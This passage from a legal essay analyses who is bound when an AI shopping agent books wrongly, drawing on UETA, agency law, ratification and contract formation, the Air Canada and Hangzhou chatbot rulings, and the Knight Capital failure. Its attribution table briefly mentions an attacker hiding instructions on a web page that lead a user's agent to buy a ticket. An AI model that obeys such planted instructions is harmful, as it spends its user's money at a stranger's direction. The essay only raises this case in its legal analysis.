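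A hijacked agent is a harder case because another person is involved. In *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, Kaner compared the 1999 draft of UETA with a rival statute for software contracts. Under the rival draft, a customer whose digital signature key was stolen could face unlimited liability unless she proved that the thief hadn't got it from a source she controlled. UETA had no such presumption, so the seller had to show that the order was the customer's own act. Kaner preferred UETA's approach but wanted to go further and put much of the risk on the businesses that choose the security procedures, since they are the ones able to improve them.

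Neither draft was written for an agent that reads a web page and follows instructions an attacker has hidden there. The table shows how section 9 would apply to this and other faults. No court has ruled on most of these situations, so the answers are inferences from the text and comments.

| What happened | Is the order the user's act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong week | Yes | Her tool sent the order |
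| The agent orders again after a lost reply | Yes, both times | Her tool sent each order |
| The network delivers one order twice | Unclear for the second copy | Her tool sent only one order |
| A thief buys a ticket with her password and his own software | No | The act was the thief's, though the password is evidence against her |
| An attacker's hidden instructions lead her agent to buy a ticket | Unclear | Her tool sent the order, but at someone else's direction |

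For an ordinary malfunction, the texts favour still attributing the agent's act to the user and leaving any relief to the law of mistake. This is sensible because the seller can't see inside the agent, and a user who could disown any order by blaming her software might keep the good bargains and reject the bad ones. She may not be able to see inside the agent either, but unlike the seller, she chose to use it and has a contract with its provider. Article 7(3) of the model law takes this approach, and its optional article 8 makes a limited exception where the seller should have known that the action was unexpected.

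Some scholars instead ask when a program's own conduct should count as intentional. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which AI agents persist with goals and form strategies, and they propose a set of factors for deciding this in each area of law. They don't want to make the program a legal person. They think attributing its acts to people already achieves the practical results that supporters of AI personhood hope for.

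### Two chatbots that made promises

Courts have dealt more with chatbots that talk to customers than with agents that buy things. Two rulings seem to conflict, since one made a company pay for what its chatbot said and the other did not.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page on the same website, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

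The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, rather than breach of contract. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to make its information accurate, it failed to take that care, and he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding offer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he paid and the bereavement fare, so he received roughly what the chatbot had promised him.

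In a Hangzhou Internet Court case reported in January 2026, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got wrong information. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was false. The user sued the provider and lost.

On the promise, the court held that an AI model isn't a legal person and can't make its own declaration of intent. The promise wasn't the provider's declaration either, because the provider had not chosen to make such commitments through the chatbot and the user had no good reason to think it had. The user also claimed compensation for the wrong information, and on that claim the court considered whether the provider was at fault. The provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and the user hadn't shown that the answer caused any loss.

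The two decisions reached different results by similar reasoning. Both rejected the idea that the chatbot could be responsible for its own words, and both then looked at what the company had done. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to inform customers about its services, including fares. The Chinese provider offered a tool that could produce text on almost any subject, and had not set it up to offer compensation. Neither ruling is a general test for AI promises, because the cases were decided under different legal systems and the Canadian tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

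The Hangzhou ruling would do little to help a traveller who wanted to disown the flight. The provider in that case won because it had never meant to make promises through the chatbot, whereas the traveller gave her agent a budget and told it to book.

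## Acting beyond instructions: authority, appearance and ratification

The traveller told her agent to book a trip, but she never asked it to buy the same flight twice. If a human assistant had bought the second ticket, she could argue that he had no power to do so. That argument falls under the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on when one person's deals bind another. American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

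### Whether a program can be an agent

Under the Restatement, agency begins when one person agrees that another will act for her and under her control, and the other consents. Both must be persons, which can include companies. A program can't consent or hold legal rights, so DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, puts it in the same class as a typewriter or a fax machine. DeMott, a Duke law professor, was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own business, but in her view the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse.

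Agency law would protect the traveller more than the rules of attribution do. Those rules assume the program is only her tool, so she can't object that it exceeded its authority. If a court treats the program like a human agent, an order outside its authority doesn't bind her unless she led the airline to believe the program had that authority or she later adopts the order.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) favour borrowing from agency law, but only by analogy. They point out that nobody can fully spell out a task for an employee or a language model, and that agency law has long dealt with the resulting gaps. Agency law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent, while computer scientists' theory of agents leaves them out. They reject applying the law directly because software doesn't consent to the job and the threat of a lawsuit can't discipline it.

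*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, makes a stronger case against the comparison. A human agent owes loyalty to one principal, while an AI agent follows rules set by its developer, host and provider as well as its user, and some of their rules override hers. Calling it her agent may lead her to trust it more than she should. This is a good reason not to rely on the program's loyalty, but it matters less to whether an order binds her to the airline, which depends on what she authorised and what the airline could reasonably believe.

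The analogy isn't needed if the provider itself agrees to be the agent. Amazon's Buy for Me feature orders goods from other brands' websites for users of Amazon's app. EcommerceBytes quotes the feature's terms: "we are acting as your agent when we place orders at your direction". Amazon is a legal person and has consented, so agency law can apply to it directly, with the software as its tool.

### What the traveller authorised

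Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to act that way.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the boss stressed the urgency and left the method to him. By the same reasoning, an instruction to book "a trip for at most $1,500" probably covers a non-refundable fare, since travellers on a budget often buy one. The answer might differ if a refundable ticket had cost only $20 more.

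The second flight is a harder case. Suppose the airline's first reply is lost and the agent orders again before it books the hotel. The two tickets together cost $1,240, which is under the $1,500 spending limit, so the limit alone doesn't determine whether the agent had authority to buy the second one. The traveller needs only one seat, but the test is what the agent reasonably believed when it placed the second order.

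Agency law can bind a principal more firmly when her agent has been careful. For example, a human assistant is ordering a plane ticket for his employer when his call to the airline drops. He checks for a booking, finds none and orders again, and then the first order goes through as well. He had good reason to think she still needed a seat, so he probably had actual authority for both purchases, and she owes $1,240. If he had ordered again without checking, she would have a better argument that the second ticket was unauthorised.

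A program has no beliefs, so a court using the analogy would have to ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same messages. The agent's logs would be the main evidence.

Authority can also end partway through a job. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer want it to continue. If the agent learns that every flight is full and then reserves the hotel anyway, the reservation is probably outside its authority. This rule doesn't help the traveller in the original example, because the agent had already booked the flight and the hotel when the car request timed out.

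### What the airline could see

An agent without actual authority can still bind the principal through *apparent authority*. The other party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did, not just to the agent's own assurances.

DeMott discusses two cases that show the limits of apparent authority. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX argued that Recovery Express had to pay because it had given him the address. The court disagreed, reasoning that a company email address shows only some connection with the company, and that if it were proof of authority, even a night watchman who had one could sign contracts for the company.

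In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its records. It told its agent to promise payment only out of a recital's takings, but he promised one singer an unconditional fee, as was normal in the business. The singers didn't know about this restriction, and the court held that it didn't protect the company.

*Kidd* supports the claim that a private spending limit is no defence against a merchant who couldn't have known of it. But Edison had given its agent the job of hiring singers, whereas the traveller may have shown the airline very little. The airline probably received her name and a card token. A token is better evidence of authority than an email address because it is meant for making payments, and it is traceable to her if she approved its use. Her position would be weaker still if she had paid for earlier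 bookings by the same agent without complaint.

The airline's belief must also be reasonable. Its booking system has no beliefs either, so a court would have to ask what a sensible airline would conclude from the order. An airline should be suspicious of an order for two seats on one flight for the same named passenger, but a hotel would have no reason to question a booking for a single $540 room. If the merchant can see the limit, for example in the agent's payment credentials, it can't reasonably believe the agent may exceed it.

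Many agents fill in a web form in the user's name. The airline then thinks it is dealing with the traveller herself and has no belief about an agent, so apparent authority is hard to apply. The Restatement bars a hidden principal from relying on secret instructions, but here the agent is hidden and the principal's name is on the ticket. A court would more likely treat the order as her own act under the rules of attribution. It could also apply section 2.05, which can make a person liable if she carelessly lets others believe that a deal is on her account and someone is harmed by justifiably relying on that belief. An airline that can easily resell the seat may have lost little by relying on it.

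A limit that merchants can't see therefore gives the traveller little protection. It has no effect if a court treats the program as her tool. If the court applies agency law instead, the limit fails if she gave the merchant good reason to trust the agent, and can help her only if the merchant had nothing but the agent's word.

Switching the agent off may not end the principal's exposure immediately. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts as long as the merchant can reasonably believe the agent still has permission. If the merchant has dealt with the agent before, she may need to tell the merchant that the agent no longer has permission.

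### Adopting a deal after the fact

Suppose the traveller had asked the agent only to compare prices, but it booked the flight, the hotel and the car. Suppose also that she had given the three companies no reason to think it could book for her. Under agency law, none of the bookings binds her unless she adopts them. Adopting them is called *ratification*, and it gives the agent's act the same effect as if she had authorised it from the start.

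Ratification means adopting an act "done by another", which creates a technical obstacle when the agent is software. The American Law Institute reports a case over a text-message advertisement in which a federal appeals court held that a company can't ratify the act of someone who doesn't qualify as its agent. The obstacle disappears if the provider is the legal agent, as Amazon says it is. If the program is only a tool, the order was already the traveller's own, so she has nothing to ratify. Ratification by a software user therefore depends on the provider's role or on a court's willingness to extend the analogy.

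She can ratify without saying so. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a standard jury instruction, lets jurors infer approval if a person voluntarily keeps the benefits of an unauthorised act after learning of it. Flying on the ticket is the clearest example. Asking the airline for a better seat would also be strong evidence that she meant to keep the booking.

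It is less clear whether a principal ratifies a transaction by accepting money from someone other than the counterparty. DeMott's *Ratification* describes *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money, but the court refused to decide that without more facts, since nothing the client signed for the fund mentioned ratification. A traveller who accepts a goodwill payment from her agent's provider could similarly argue to the airline that she did not ratify the agent's transaction by accepting it.

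#### What she has to know

Ratification counts only if the principal knows the material facts. In *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, a husband agreed to lease out a farm he owned jointly with his wife and to give the tenant an option to buy it. She received some of the proceeds, but she hadn't ratified the deal because she didn't know the money came from a lease with an option. In *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), by contrast, an Arkansas firm knew that its agent had signed an advertising contract, though it didn't know all of the terms. The firm accepted some of the benefits, and the court held it to the whole contract.

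The difference seems to be that the Arkansas firm knew enough to ask questions. If the traveller sees a hotel confirmation and checks in without reading it, she will struggle to reject the cancellation terms later. If she flies on one ticket without knowing that the agent bought two, she hasn't adopted the second. Users are likely to be unaware of duplicates, since the agents in Li's tests rarely noticed their own. If a user replies "great, thanks" to a report that leaves out the extra ticket, she has approved only what the report describes.

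The principal may even be able to take back an approval she gave too soon. A Guam statute, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, lets a person rescind a ratification made with "an imperfect knowledge of the material facts", though not every place has such a statute.

#### How long she can wait

DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. Suppose the traveller waits a week before deciding whether to ratify the $620 flight booking. The airline carries the risk during that week, because she can keep the ticket if the fare rises to $900, or reject it and buy a cheaper one if the fare falls to $400.

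The Restatement limits this advantage. Under section 4.05, the principal can't ratify after the other party has withdrawn or after events have made ratification unfair to that party. Under English law, the other party can't withdraw in this way, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal and overrides the withdrawal.

The legal effect of the traveller's silence depends on where she is dealing. In Germany, if the hotel asks whether she accepts the booking and she doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats her as having refused. Under the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), a North Carolina jury instruction, a principal who learns the facts and stays silent in case the deal turns out to be profitable has ratified it. To avoid being bound, she must reject the whole agreement within a reasonable time. A traveller who doesn't want the bookings is therefore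 safer if she promptly tells each company that she rejects them.

### One trip or three deals

By now the traveller may want the flight but not the hotel. Section 4.07 of the Restatement bars partial ratification, so she must adopt the whole of "an act, contract, or other single transaction" or none of it. The California jury instruction cites a decision under which a principal "cannot split an agency transaction" to get the benefits without the burdens. Whether she can keep only the flight therefore depends on whether the trip is one transaction or three.

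DeMott's explanation of the rule favours three. Partial ratification would hold the other party to terms it never agreed to. But if the traveller keeps the flight and refuses the hotel, the airline still gets the deal it made, a seat for $620, which included no promise about the hotel. The table shows how the answer depends on how the agent bought the trip, assuming it had no authority for any of it.

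| What the agent bought | Transactions | What the traveller may do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, hotel and car from three companies | Three | Keep any of them and refuse the others |
| The same trip as a package from one seller | One | Keep it all for $1,370 or refuse it all |
| The same flight in two separate orders | Probably two | Keep one ticket and refuse the other |
| An outbound and return flight on one ticket | One | Keep both directions or neither |

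She could argue that the trip was a single transaction because the agent carried it out as one plan. That would usually hurt her, since keeping the $620 flight would also commit her to the $540 room. But it would help if the car booking had failed without her knowledge. Suppose the hotel is 40 miles from the nearest station, and she accepts the flight and hotel because the agent has reported that the car is booked too. If the trip is one transaction, the missing car is probably a material fact, and her acceptance may not count. If each booking is a separate transaction, she knew every material fact about the flight, and her acceptance of it stands. In either case, she can't ratify the car booking, because there isn't one.

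If she ratifies a deal, she also accepts all its terms. She can't keep the room and reject the $90 cancellation fee. If the agent got a lower rate by falsely telling the hotel that she belonged to a motoring club, ratifying the booking makes her answerable for that statement too.

Dutch law is more flexible and may require a merchant to accept partial ratification as part of its duty to limit its losses. The merchant can still claim the rest of its loss from the agent, though DeMott warns that the agent may be unable to pay.

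A traveller who keeps a booking can also lose her claim against the agent. In the US, ratification normally releases that claim, unless the principal ratifies to avoid a loss that the agent's conduct would otherwise cause her. In DeMott's example, an agent lent the principal's money without permission to a borrower who then became insolvent. The principal can claim repayment in the borrower's bankruptcy without releasing the agent. A traveller who uses a non-refundable ticket to avoid losing $620 might rely on this exception against the provider, if a court accepts that the provider was her agent.

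### Who pays the merchant if she refuses

Suppose the traveller refuses the hotel booking and a court agrees that it doesn't bind her. If a human assistant had made the booking, the hotel could seek damages from him. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who contracts for someone else implicitly promises that he has the power to do so, which is called the *implied warranty of authority*. If the hotel could resell the $540 room for only $400, it could claim the $140 difference from the assistant. It would have no claim if the traveller ratified the booking, if the hotel knew that the assistant lacked authority, or if he had made clear that he wasn't promising that he had it.

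A program can't make such a promise or pay for breaking it. Desai and Riedl list what a human agent risks by exceeding his authority, including liability for the deal and losing his pay, and find no equivalent for software.

*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the provider is the only plausible legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. In its terms for Buy for Me, Amazon comes close to accepting that it is the legal agent. If Amazon places an order that the customer never requested, the brand could argue that Amazon had promised it was acting with the customer's authority. Such disputes are plausible. Modern Retail (2026) reports that one merchant, who had never joined the programme, received a series of orders from "buyforme.amazon" addresses, many for goods she no longer sold or had run out of.

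OpenAI has described its role in different ways. When it launched Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for shopping inside ChatGPT, it compared ChatGPT to "a digital personal shopper", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. A human personal shopper would owe the merchant a warranty of authority. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do and for "transactions made on your behalf", and require them to supervise the agents and take payment errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in terms of service, dates these responsibilities to September 30, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet.

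OpenAI's general terms also cap its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or the fees she paid in the previous twelve months. If she had paid nothing and the cap held, she could recover at most $100 of a $620 fare. Consumer law may override such a cap, particularly in the European Union.

The airline and the hotel never agreed to those terms, so the terms can't take away any claim they have against OpenAI. But it would be difficult to show that they have one, because OpenAI could reply that it supplied a tool and the traveller did the buying. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case that might help them, in which a court let job applicants pursue Workday on the theory that its screening software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That ruling concerned discrimination and let the claims proceed without deciding them, so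 it is only modest support for a warranty in a sale.

The firm that deploys the agent might also be liable under the warranty. If a travel company builds a booking service on OpenAI's model and places orders for its customers, it is the business most like a human travel agent, and a merchant could reasonably hold it to the warranty. But when a company uses an agent to do its own purchasing, the deployer is also the principal. If it escapes the contract because the agent had no authority, making it pay under a warranty would remove most of the benefit of escaping.

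AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. It doesn't decide which of them should pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) quotes the law firm Gamma Law on the same gap, and reports that responsibility must fall on a user, a developer, an operator or some other legal person. That person may be the merchant. If the traveller isn't bound and nobody gave a warranty, the hotel bears the loss from the empty room.

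When a human assistant exceeds his authority, the hotel can recover from him or his principal, but when software does so, releasing the traveller may leave the hotel with no one to sue. This gives courts a practical reason to prefer the view that the program is the traveller's tool.

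## Which completed steps already bind

Even if the orders count as the traveller's own and her agent stayed within its authority, she owes a company nothing unless she and the company made a contract. A contract requires an *offer*, which is a proposal the other side can turn into a deal simply by agreeing, and an *acceptance*, which is that agreement. Computers send several messages for every sale, so it is often hard to tell which one was the acceptance.

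### Messages that look like agreement

A price list or web page is usually an invitation to make an offer. The customer makes the offer by placing an order, and the seller accepts it by confirming the sale or dispatching the goods. Before that, the seller's computer may send an acknowledgement, which shows only that the order arrived, though some sellers acknowledge and accept in one message.

An agent's status report doesn't reliably show whether a completed step binds the principal. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, points out that a platform may treat a purchase as complete once the agent places the order, even if the merchant later rejects the order or accepts it only on shipment.

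UETA, the US model law on electronic contracts, doesn't change the ordinary rules on offer and acceptance. Its comments give the example of a car maker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's computer. If the supplier's computer confirms the order because it meets preset conditions, both sides of the deal are automated. If an employee has to review and accept the order, only the car maker's side is. In that case, an automatic reply sent before the employee reviews the order probably only acknowledges receipt.

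### A thousand vials and a tracking number

The difference decided *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. Corinthian, a drug distributor, regularly bought the DTP vaccine from its manufacturer, Lederle. Lederle stated in its price lists that it could change prices without notice and that all orders were subject to acceptance at its home office.

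In May 1986, Lederle decided to raise the price to $171 a vial starting May 20, because lawsuits over the vaccine had made insurance hard to get. Corinthian somehow found out on May 19. That day it called Lederle's computerised ordering line and asked for 1,000 vials, when its largest order since the start of 1985 had been for 100. The computer gave it a tracking number. Corinthian also sent two written confirmations stating a price of $64.32 a vial.

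On June 3, Lederle shipped 50 vials and invoiced them at $64.32 each. In an accompanying letter, it explained that the 50 were an exception to its usual terms, that the other 950 would cost $171 each, and that Corinthian could cancel those by June 13. Corinthian kept the 50 vials and sued for the rest at the old price, which was $101,346 less in total.

The court treated the price lists as invitations to make offers, along with the letter announcing the increase, which Lederle had written for all its customers. Corinthian therefore made the first offer when it phoned in its order. Lederle didn't accept that offer by issuing the tracking number, because the court considered this an "automated, ministerial act". The court cited earlier cases in which sellers had logged or acknowledged purchase orders without agreeing to them.

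Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute behind most US sales law, a seller can accept an order by shipping goods, even if they aren't what the buyer ordered. The shipment is not an acceptance if the seller promptly tells the buyer that it is sending the wrong goods only as an accommodation, meaning a favour. Lederle shipped 50 vials in response to Corinthian's order for 1,000, and its letter made clear that this was a favour. The shipment was therefore a counteroffer, which Corinthian could accept or reject, and Lederle had never agreed to sell the other 950 vials at $64.32.

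The court added that Lederle would have won even if a contract for 1,000 had formed. When it settled an earlier lawsuit, Corinthian agreed to buy on Lederle's standard terms, which let Lederle change prices before shipment and ration supply.

In engineering terms, Corinthian's order was committed once Lederle's computer recorded it. A software agent that looked up the order could have correctly reported that 1,000 vials were on order, but its principal would have been unwise to promise them to anyone.

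The case leaves open whether a computer can accept an order, because Lederle had reserved that decision for its home office. An airline that sets its system to take payment and issue tickets has left the decision to the system, so a ticket number is much better evidence of a contract than Lederle's tracking number was. A reservation code alone is weaker evidence, since some airlines hold a seat before the customer pays. If an agent crashes during the hold, before paying, its user may have no ticket and owe nothing.

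### Terms that postpone the contract

Sellers can write the *Corinthian* result into their terms. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025) for its UK site, the customer's order is an offer, and the "Order Confirmation" email only acknowledges it. Amazon accepts when it dispatches the product and sends a second email confirming dispatch. Until then, the customer can cancel an order for most products at no cost.

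This gives a user some protection from a duplicate order. If her agent orders a tent, loses the reply and orders another, she has made two offers, but she buys nothing until Amazon dispatches a tent. She can cancel the extra order if she notices in time. Amazon also limits customers to normal household quantities, even across repeated orders, so it has grounds to refuse an agent that keeps ordering the same thing.

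Under the same terms, if Amazon sends an order in several packages, each dispatch creates a separate contract for the contents of that package. Suppose the agent orders a tent and two sleeping bags, and Amazon dispatches the tent before finding that the bags are out of stock. The user won't pay for the bags, but the contract for the tent still binds her, although she may have a separate right to return it.

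A seller can lose this protection by wording its automatic email carelessly. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed an older pricing error in which Amazon's UK site took orders for an iPaq at £7.32. Amazon's automatic email didn't make clear whether Amazon was accepting the order or only confirming receipt, and it told customers how to cancel "this contract". The firm thought this might leave Amazon bound to sell at that price. It also questioned whether Amazon had brought its conditions to the customer's attention well enough to rely on them.

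### Acknowledgements and order buttons in Europe

Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, from 2000, requires an online seller to acknowledge a consumer's order electronically and without undue delay. The order and the acknowledgement each count as received once the recipient can access them. But national law still decides when the contract forms, and the article doesn't make the acknowledgement an acceptance, so a traveller whose agent receives no acknowledgement can't assume she has no contract.

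The Consumer Rights Directive requires an order button to carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the button doesn't, the contract or order doesn't bind the consumer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a hotel booking in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A man used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a German hotel for five nights. He clicked "I'll reserve", entered the guests' names and then clicked a button labelled "complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel billed him €2,240 in cancellation fees.

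The hotel argued that the button was clear enough. The CJEU ruled that only the words on the button count, although another German court had been willing to look at the whole ordering process. The CJEU reasoned that a consumer shouldn't have to work out from the surrounding pages whether a click commits him to pay. It left the local court to decide whether "complete booking" passes this test in German. The local court had already expressed doubts, because people also use "booking" for a free reservation.

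The rule applies even if the duty to pay depends on a later condition, as the CJEU held in a case described in SCL's *CJEU considers status of order button* (2024). A hotel therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that a booking is free unless the guest cancels. If the traveller's hotel were in Germany and its booking button were badly labelled, she might not owe even the $90 fee.

It is unclear how the rule applies when software clicks the button. The CJEU wanted consumers to know exactly when they take on a duty to pay, and a label that only a program reads doesn't tell them. The hotel would answer that it labelled its button correctly and couldn't have done more. If the agent books through a direct connection, there may be no button. The hotel would then have to rely on the broader requirement that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" the obligation to pay, and argue that the agent's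 acknowledgement counts as hers.

### When the acceptance never arrives

The car company may have accepted the traveller's order in a message that her agent never received. Under the traditional rule in England and the US, an acceptance by letter binds once the sender posts it, even if the letter gets lost. English law requires an acceptance by a faster method, such as telephone or telex, to arrive before it binds.

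In *Entores v Miles Far East Corporation* (1955), Lord Justice Denning said that a person who makes an offer is bound by an instant acceptance he didn't receive if that was his own fault. In his example, the ink runs out on that person's teleprinter and his clerk doesn't ask for the message again. If the person who made the offer wasn't at fault, there is no contract, even though the sender reasonably believed that the message had arrived.

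An agent that crashes, or stops waiting for a reply too soon, is like the teleprinter without ink. A reply lost on the network is more like the case in which the recipient is not at fault. Whether the traveller has hired a car may therefore depend on where the reply was lost. In the US, it is less certain how far the posting rule extends to messages between computers, but section 15 of UETA defines receipt. A message is received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows about it. A confirmation that reached the agent's mailbox just before the crash has therefore been received.

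If the request is still in transit, as in a late commit, the traveller has made an offer that the company hasn't yet accepted. She can normally withdraw it if her withdrawal reaches the company before the company accepts. An email to the company's bookings address might be enough. But a late request may go through within minutes, and she would have to know about the fault before then.

### Starting the work and delivering part of it

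An offer sometimes becomes irrevocable before the other side has finished what it was asked to do. Suppose a firm's agent offers a translator $500 to deliver a 40-page manual by Friday, and makes clear that only the finished work will count as acceptance. She has translated 25 pages when the agent crashes, restarts without its records, and withdraws the offer. Under section 45 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law, the withdrawal is too late because she gained the right to finish when she started. If she delivers on time, the firm owes her $500. She hasn't promised to finish, but she can't claim the fee if she stops at page 25.

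An offer often leaves the other side free to accept by promising or by starting work. Starting then binds both sides. If an agent orders 200 printed invitations and the printer begins the job, the printer has promised to complete it and the customer can no longer withdraw. Preparation, such as clearing a space on the press, isn't enough. Under the UCC, a customer buying goods who hears nothing within a reasonable time may treat the offer as having lapsed.

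If a seller performs only part of a contract, what the customer owes depends on whether the contract is *divisible*, meaning that the parties have matched each part of the work to its own part of the price. An order for four train tickets at $30 each is probably divisible. If the seller issues only two, the customer owes $60 for those and still has a claim for the missing two. A $90 return fare is harder to divide, because neither direction has its own price and the passenger may have no use for a one-way trip.

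If a delivery doesn't match a single-delivery contract, a US buyer of goods can usually reject all of it, accept all of it, or keep some complete units and reject the rest. Her agent may make that choice for her by accident. If it marks a partial delivery as accepted, she may have to pay for items that are of little use without the missing ones.

### Whether the missing car releases her from the rest

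The traveller bought her flight and hotel room from separate sellers, and each can still supply what it sold, though the flight and room may be of little use to her without a car. If one company had sold her the whole trip, its failure to provide the car might have let her end the contract or at least pay less.

A contract can make one step depend on another. The agent could have reserved the room on condition that a car was available, but hotels rarely agree to such terms. A room with free cancellation would have given her almost the same protection.

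Without an agreed condition, she could argue *frustration of purpose*, which ends a contract when an unexpected event destroys the purpose both sides had in mind. The classic case is *Krell v Henry* (1903). Henry agreed to pay £75 to use rooms in London for two days to watch the coronation processions of Edward VII. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. Henry didn't have to pay the remaining £50, because both sides had understood that the whole purpose of the contract was to give him a view of the processions.

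One judge contrasted this with a cab hired at a higher price to take someone to the Epsom races on Derby Day. If the race is called off, the passenger still has to pay, because the race was only his own reason for the journey. The traveller's hotel is in much the same position as the cab driver. It sold a room, it probably didn't know about the car, and the room is still available. Her argument would be stronger if the hotel had sold the stay as part of a driving tour, but even then a failed request for one hire car is a fairly ordinary risk.

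#### Packages under EU law

EU package-travel law can make one business responsible for the whole trip, even if other companies supply the flight, room and car. Under the 2015 directive, services can form a package if the traveller chooses them together at a single point of sale before she agrees to pay. Separate purchases can also form a package if the first seller passes her name, payment details and email address to a second seller, and she books with the second within 24 hours. Looser combinations, which the directive calls "linked travel arrangements", give travellers some protection if a business goes bankrupt, but don't make one seller answerable for another's service.

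The Council adopted Directive (EU) 2026/1024 on March 30, 2026, and it removes that category, according to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry. Travel Extra's *EU parliament debates major update to the Package Travel Directive* describes a clearer definition of a package, which keeps the 24-hour test for purchases made with data from the first trader. Some combinations can stay outside the rules if the seller informs the customer beforehand, according to Travel Extra's *Revised Package Travel Directive to include new definition of package*. Member states have 28 months to write the changes into national law, and the changes apply six months after that, EUbusiness reports, so travellers won't benefit before early 2029.

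An agent can book three services in less than a minute, so the 24-hour limit will rarely matter. Who passed on the traveller's data matters more. If the agent is her own tool and types her details into three websites, neither the airline nor the hotel has sent her details to anyone, and she probably has three separate contracts. If a travel company's agent lets her choose the whole trip in one conversation and then takes her agreement to pay, the company looks more like the organiser of a package. The law firm CMS gives this reading some support in *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays*, where it describes the revised directive as putting more weight on how the booking works commercially and less on technical distinctions that travellers can't see.

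Even a package wouldn't help with every half-booked trip. If the traveller agreed to buy all three services from an organiser, the organiser has to deal with the missing car. But if the agent crashed after buying only the flight and the hotel, the package may contain only those two.

### The trip, leg by leg

The table covers the case where the traveller authorised each order, no package rules apply and nobody has grounds to set a contract aside. Merchants can reserve money before they accept an order, so a pending charge on her card doesn't prove that there is a contract.

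| Leg | Is there a contract? | What she owes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, confirmed with a ticket | Yes | $620 |
| Hotel, confirmed | Yes | $540, or $90 if she cancels |
| Car, request never arrived | No | Nothing |
| Car, company sent only a receipt | Not yet | Nothing unless the company accepts |
| Car, company accepted but the reply was lost | Probably, if the fault was at the agent's end. Otherwise it depends on the posting rule | $210 or any cancellation charge, if there is a contract |
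| Car, request still in transit | Not yet | Nothing if her withdrawal arrives before the company accepts |

Her agent never sent her the email meant to confirm the trip, but this changes none of these answers. The email was a report from her own tool, and neither the airline nor the hotel made its contract depend on it.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

On August 1, 2012, a much larger automated task went wrong at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

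Knight filled customers' orders with a program called a router, which split each order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An older function, Power Peg, had once done this while counting the shares already bought or sold, so that it stopped when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

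In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that switch set, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. With no counter to stop it, that server kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

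Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

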